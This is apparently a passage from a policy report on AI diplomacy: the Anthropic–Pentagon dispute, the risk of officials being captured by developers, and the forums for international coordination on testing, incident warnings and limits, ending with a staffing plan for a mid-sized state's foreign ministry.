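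American courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In October the company asked the full court for a rehearing. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

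Both the government and Anthropic have a serious argument. A democracy doesn't normally let a supplier decide how its armed forces fight, and a general can't base plans on software that the supplier might restrict. But Anthropic knows better than its customers where its models are unreliable, and other companies are free to refuse work that they consider wrong. The case also matters for other developers, who will be less willing to set a safety limit if insisting on one can lose them government business.

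The restriction on surveillance covered only Americans, so a foreign government whose citizens use the same models gained nothing from it. Its envoy would have had to ask Anthropic separately for similar protection. The company might have agreed, but the American government could have put the same pressure on it to drop that promise.

The appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Foreign customers face that risk too, plus the risk that the American government will pressure the company. A ministry that buys an American or Chinese model for sensitive work should therefore find out whether the developer can change or switch off the model from abroad, and keep an alternative ready.

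An envoy who meets a developer during such a dispute may also appear to take its side. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids diplomats to interfere in the host country's internal affairs, and says they should conduct official business with the host government through its foreign ministry or another agreed ministry. It doesn't stop them from talking to companies. The safest practice is to tell the host government which safety subjects the envoy discusses with developers, to meet several developers on the same terms, and to stay out of the court case. Anything the envoy needs the developer to do for years, such as reporting accidents abroad, should also be in an agreement with the host government.

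### Choosing between the tools

Capture happens when officials start to serve the interests of the companies they deal with, often without noticing. Forus' *Tech for Democracy* describes how a Danish-led initiative found it difficult to cooperate with technology companies while remaining critical of them. Each tool for dealing with developers carries this risk to a different degree.

| Tool | Access gained | Leverage | Risk of capture |
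|---|---|---|---|
| Envoy | Policy staff, and sometimes senior executives | Low alone, higher with a large market behind it | High, because meetings depend on goodwill and companies offer good jobs |
| Voluntary pledge | Only what companies choose to publish | Public embarrassment | High, because companies help to write the terms |
| Testing agreement | Unreleased models and technical staff | Moderate; testers can find flaws but can't stop a release | Moderate, because harsh findings could cost the institute its access |
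| Seat for companies in talks | Technical advice while states draft a text | Low for the ministry | Moderate, because large companies can send more people than small states |
| Regulation | Records and reports that the law requires | High, through fines and access to the market | Moderate while officials write the law, lower once it is in force |

Regulation gives governments the most leverage because companies can't opt out of it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. When the EU published a voluntary code in July 2025 to help companies comply, Meta refused to sign it but still had to obey the Act if it wanted to sell its models in Europe.

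Few countries can do this alone. A developer might stop offering its models in a small market that made difficult demands, and a country's laws can't reach a foreign company that does no business there. Regulation is also slow, and officials who have never seen an unreleased model are likely to regulate it badly. Klynge told VentureBeat in 2019 that good rules depend on governments having some insight into how the technology works.

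The tools therefore work better together. Governments learn from testing what to regulate, and developers have a reason to allow testing if they expect regulation. An envoy can arrange access and explain each side to the other, but has little to bargain with unless the envoy's government can make rules or belongs to a group that can. Pledges are most useful as drafts for legislation. The Seoul commitments gave lawmakers a list of duties that companies had already called reasonable, and California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires the largest developers to publish safety plans much like those they had promised.

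For a ministry with a dozen people working on AI, a resident ambassador in San Francisco would take up too much of the team. The ministry could instead name one official to deal with developers, who would travel with a tester from the AI safety institute. Companies will find it harder to win over two people than one, and the tester will notice when a company gives a promotional answer to a technical question. The two should keep a written record of each meeting and share it with the officials who draft regulation.

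A foreign ministry's first request to AI developers should be modest. Each leading developer could name someone for the ministry to call at any hour if one of the developer's models causes trouble in the country, and the ministry could test the number twice a year. A developer has little reason to refuse this. If one does, or if nobody answers, the ministry has some reason to doubt the company's other promises before it has to depend on them.

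## Choosing forums for coordination on advanced AI

A telephone number for each developer helps in an emergency, but a ministry also has to agree with other governments on tests, warnings and limits. Several groups of governments now discuss these subjects, and few countries can afford to send people to all of them.

| Forum | Who takes part | Task | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Leaders, ministers and companies that the host invites | Political declarations | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 |
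| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | Shared methods for testing models | Not announced |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Reports on the evidence | First full report, 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, plus companies, researchers and civil society | Discussion | New York, 3–4 May 2027 |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Joint positions among allies | 2027 summit, which the United States hosts |
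| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states that signed its founding convention | Training and technical cooperation | Not announced |

### The summits that began at Bletchley

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Further summits took place in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement in Paris.

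The New Delhi summit of February 2026 brought the United States back. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. But the declaration is voluntary and deals mostly with access to AI and its benefits. The text from the Indian Ministry of External Affairs recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and mentions a shared collection of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that people had discussed risks such as loss of control with great urgency in the corridors, but that the official outcome didn't include these risks.

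Seeking more signatures may have weakened the text, but the host and the American government had also changed since Bletchley. The American delegation in New Delhi warned against centralised global control of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*.

The summits have no permanent staff, and each host chooses the theme. Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for 2027 and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to shape the programme. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) invites governments, companies and researchers to preparatory events in the months before the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

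The most useful results of the AI summits have been an annual scientific report and a network of AI safety institutes, because work on both continues between summits. A ministry can use a summit to have its leader announce something officials have already agreed on. A summit is a poor place to start negotiating, because the next host may drop the subject.

### The network of AI safety institutes

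Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network confirmed its current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator.

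The new name leaves out "safety", and the network now focuses on how to measure what models can do. This narrower focus probably made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its testing body, CAISI, would use the network to advocate for American interests and rigorous measurement.

The members began by testing their own methods. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the same Meta model through three public tests, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They met weekly and recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. When two teams got different scores, they could then check whether a setting explained the difference. Governments that skip this check may suspect each other of bias when they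 have only used different settings.

Later exercises were closer to real risks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a test of whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a test of AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led both tests.

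The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It advises testers to compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones and to try different prompts.

The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Nor does it cover how to interpret results. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

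The network's larger weakness is that China isn't a member, so the institutes can't use it to compare methods with the Chinese government, which supervises many of the leading developers. China is building its own arrangements. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their tests.

### Two scientific reports with one chair

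The governments at Bletchley asked for a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI. For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

The UN General Assembly created a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. UNRIC's *AI explained* describes the panel as 40 experts from every region who serve in a personal capacity and have no regulatory role. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations (2026) called the panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July, the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. The safety report had come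 out five months earlier, but fewer governments took part in it.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's findings. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The length of software tasks that agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lag behind. The panel also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

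The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Their decision has not settled doubts about the panel. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. The United States was one of only two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

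A government should be careful about treating the two reports as independent confirmation of each other, since they have the same chair and draw on much of the same literature. The panel's remit extends to culture, child safety and the environment, which leaves it less room to address severe risks.

### What the first UN Dialogue produced

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, it was the broadest meeting governments have held on AI.

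It was also short. Divided equally among the 163 delegations, 12 hours of meetings would have given each less than four and a half minutes to speak. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted statements and advised governments to use the ten months before the next session to prepare more structured proposals.

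The main result was a summary by the two co-chairs, which governments did not have to negotiate or adopt. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI has great promise, provided governments weigh its risks and countries build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and institutions persist, and closing them needs investment and cooperation.
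- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to bring existing efforts together.

None of these points concerns testing dangerous models, warning other countries or preventing loss of control, although safe and secure AI was one of the meeting's four themes. Governments' priorities may explain this. Tanner and colleagues report that, in more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

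Costa Rica asked states to agree on shared terms and comparable ways to classify risks before the 2027 session, according to a United Nations transcript. This was one of the more practical suggestions, and such an agreement would be useful even to governments that disagree about regulation.

The Dialogue may not continue after 2027. The resolution, reproduced in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), schedules meetings "initially" in 2026 and 2027 and none after that. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate, so it could still be writing reports for the Dialogue after the meetings have ended.

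### Where governments stand

The United States prefers to spread its technology and leave oversight to individual countries. The White House adviser it sent to Geneva spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight and urged countries to build their own AI capabilities on American technology. Washington also leads Pax Silica, an alliance with 24 signatories that covers supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Participants at a Brookings meeting in July said many members wanted assurances that they would keep access to the best American models, after the US government had delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

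China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance and emphasises help for poorer countries. Its ambassador in Geneva defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). In July, 29 countries signed the founding convention of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China's UN ambassador said the organization would complement the UN's work, China Daily (2026) reported. Speakers at the Brookings meeting were less impressed because they saw no Western signatories, few African ones and no clear commitments.

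Russia also supports a central role for the UN. Its deputy foreign minister told the UN's technology envoy during the Dialogue that Russia hoped for constructive work there and in the scientific panel, according to the state news agency Sputnik. Russia gives up little by supporting them, since neither body can bind it.

The EU wants a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned in Geneva against a race to the bottom. It has also joined Pax Silica, so Washington will talk to EU members about AI mostly as a matter of trade and supply chains.

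Developing countries' positions differ, but many want equipment and skills before new rules. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental body of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. A Zambian diplomat said at a briefing attended by China Daily that access to computing power is the main constraint for most African countries. Pakistan's ambassador said developing countries need the data and tools to develop AI themselves, not only finished products.

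These positions make a strong UN agreement on severe risks unlikely. But a government that wants computing power may still accept a duty to name an emergency contact, especially if the offer includes training for that person.

### The G7 and the case for small groups

The G7 can agree faster because it has few members, most of them allies. France invited the heads of several AI companies to the Évian summit in June 2026, along with leaders from India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. The leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents and adopted a declaration on protecting children online.

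Since 2023, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process has asked developers to follow a voluntary code, and companies can report on how they do so. Officials updated the reporting system in May 2026, but the texts G7 leaders issued in June didn't mention it. The G7 also leaves out China, and its priorities change every year with the host.

Cyber diplomacy has a better model for a small group that grows, the Counter Ransomware Initiative. The White House started it in October 2021 by bringing together governments that wanted to fight ransomware, but did not invite Russia, where many ransomware gangs operate. Digital Watch's *The State of Cyber Diplomacy* (2023) reports that Bernd Pichlmayer, a former adviser to Austria's chancellor, said at a panel that the initiative had grown from 28 countries to more than 40. By October 2024 it had 68 members.

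The members divide the work. For example, Australia has led on disrupting the gangs, Germany on diplomacy, and Britain and Singapore on the flow of money. They meet at a yearly summit and exchange technical information between meetings. A member that dislikes a statement can decline to sign it without blocking the others.

In 2023, two years after the Counter Ransomware Initiative began, most of its members pledged that their central governments would not pay ransoms. At that point, the UN talks that included Russia had only just listed ransomware as a threat.

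It's much less clear that the initiative has reduced crime. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. But payments had risen sharply in 2023, two years after the initiative began, and police broke up one of the largest gangs in early 2024. The initiative may have helped the police to cooperate, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the police work.

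Pichlmayer advised governments to start with like-minded partners on a narrow problem and then expand. Massimo Marotti, an Italian ambassador on the same panel, agreed that small groups could speed up work in larger forums, but warned that without a general agreement, states could end up with conflicting sets of rules. Governments are already moving toward that outcome on AI, with Pax Silica on one side and the World AI Cooperation Organization on the other.

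### Which forum suits which job

**Shared scientific assessment.** In the best design so far, many governments nominate independent experts, who write a report that no government can edit. Both existing AI reports came out quickly under this arrangement. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, which takes longer but makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. A government can easily ignore an AI report it never approved, as the United States may do with the UN AI panel's report.

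Annual reports also go out of date quickly. If the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, it grows three- to eightfold in a year. The panel plans shorter briefs between its annual reports, but the announced subjects are the environment, child safety and how well rules work. A short update on agents every four months would help ministries more. The safety report is the better source on severe risks, but the UN panel is more likely to reach governments that had no part in that report.

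A small technical group works best for developing common testing methods. The network ran three joint exercises in its first year or so, because its members could settle details at weekly meetings and didn't need a political agreement. But outsiders may see the results as a Western standard, especially since China has a rival initiative. The network could reduce this risk by publishing one harmless test with all its settings and asking Chinese testers to repeat it. If the scores matched, both sides would know they could at least measure the same thing.

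**Incident warnings.** The evidence favours direct links between the governments most likely to need them, such as the planned channel between the United States and China, along with a wider coalition modelled on the ransomware initiative. The coalition could begin with 15 or 20 governments that each name a duty office and agree on a common warning form. Other countries could join once their duty office had answered a test call.

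But governments faced a common enemy in ransomware, whereas a member would often have to report an AI accident at one of its own companies. The promise not to use first warnings as evidence of fault would therefore matter even more in a group than between two governments. A warning sent to 60 countries would probably leak, so the sender should tell the affected countries first and give the rest a version without technical details.

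**Limits on dangerous development.** No existing forum is suited to setting these limits. The G7 and the network don't include China, the American and Chinese talks leave out everyone else, and the summits last only a few days. As with other rules on AI, a small group of governments with leading developers could write the first draft. The record of the UN's cyber experts supports this design, but they never had to restrain a profitable industry, so the evidence is weaker for this task than for any of the others.

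The United States and China might also choose limits that suit their own companies, so the group should publish its drafts and give countries without developers a fixed date to comment. Participants in the Brookings meeting thought the UN was unlikely to produce much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

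**Including states without developers.** The UN Dialogue is the best forum for including these states because every country can attend, and the resolution encourages voluntary support to help developing countries take part. But the Dialogue takes no decisions and has only one more scheduled session. Its members could make it more useful by asking for things that smaller groups can deliver, such as places on testing courses or access to a warning network. One participant in the Brookings meeting compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating other bodies. This seems about right, as long as some of those bodies agree to be coordinated.

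### One ambassador in two forums

In July 2026 El Salvador's Egriselda López co-chaired the AI Dialogue and, two weeks later, chaired the Global Mechanism's first substantive session. EU Cyber Direct saw this as an unusual and possibly brief chance to connect two groups of diplomats who deal with many of the same risks. An ambassador who hears both discussions can notice when the two groups are about to duplicate work, and can invite an AI expert to a cyber meeting without a new mandate.

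The arrangement also had drawbacks. Chairing either forum is a lot of work for a small country's mission. The Mechanism's members were already arguing about López's power to appoint people, and a government that distrusts her in one forum may also distrust her in the other. El Salvador had joined Pax Silica in June, which gave America's rivals a possible reason to question her neutrality in both. EU Cyber Direct also warned that delegations with too few experts for the cyber talks would be at the same disadvantage in the AI talks.

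The overlap was brief. On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, as co-chairs for 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. López remains chair of the Mechanism and could brief them on what its thematic groups learn about AI in December. A regular exchange between the UN offices that support the two forums would be a more durable link. A ministry can create its own link immediately by having one diplomat in New York follow both forums.

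### How a mid-sized state might use 12 people

Suppose a country of 20 million people has no leading AI developer and isn't in the G7. It has a small AI safety institute that doesn't belong to the international network. Its foreign ministry has 12 people working on AI, most of them career diplomats. The ministry might divide them like this for 2027:

| Work | People | Reason | Sign that the number should change |
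|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | 3 | The country may need a quick answer from Washington or Beijing | Release one person once both capitals reliably answer unannounced test calls |
| Testing methods and the network | 2 | The institute needs partners to check its results | Add one if the network invites the institute to a joint test; remove one if a year passes without shared work |
| Limits on dangerous development | 2 | Countries without developers need a common position before others finish a draft | Add two if the United States and China begin negotiating limits |
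| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | 2 | The country has an equal seat here and can find allies | Remove one if the General Assembly doesn't extend the Dialogue after May 2027; add one if it gains power to adopt texts |
| Summit series | 1 | Leaders' attention is useful for a few weeks a year | Remove the post if the Geneva summit produces nothing on severe risks |
| Developers | 1 | Companies often learn of accidents first | Add one if a model from abroad causes a serious accident in the country |
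| Head of the team | 1 | Somebody must set priorities and reach the minister | No change |

Staffing a desk day and night usually takes at least five people, so the three people on warnings would rely on the national cyber response team for the night shift and spend their own time agreeing on contacts, forms and exercises with other countries. They could also recruit the first members of a warning coalition. A mid-sized state is well placed to do this because neither the United States nor China would see it as a rival.

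A third or fourth diplomat at the UN would mostly write reports about other countries' speeches, because the Dialogue meets for two days and adopts nothing. Some officials would still want to send more people, since a mid-sized country has the same formal standing there as a great power. That's a fair argument for a country whose main worry is access to AI. One of the first two diplomats should be in New York and follow the Global Mechanism as well. The other can stay in the capital, turn the scientific panel's findings into advice for ministers, and gather support for Costa Rica's idea of shared terms.

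If the United States and China agree on limits to AI development, they may do so quickly, and a country that has already worked out a position with ten others has a better chance of being heard. Other officials might prefer to leave such limits to the great powers, and the two people assigned to the subject could spend a year on drafts that nobody uses. Until there is an agreement, though, those two can also help with warnings when an accident happens.

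The New York session and the Geneva summit are seven weeks apart, so the UN and summit staff should prepare for them together. For example, they could propose a common list of emergency contacts in New York in May and ask leaders to endorse it in Geneva in June. The ministry should review the whole table in July 2027, because by then it will know whether the Dialogue is likely to continue, whether the Swiss hosts put severe risks on the agenda, and how many of its test calls went unanswered.
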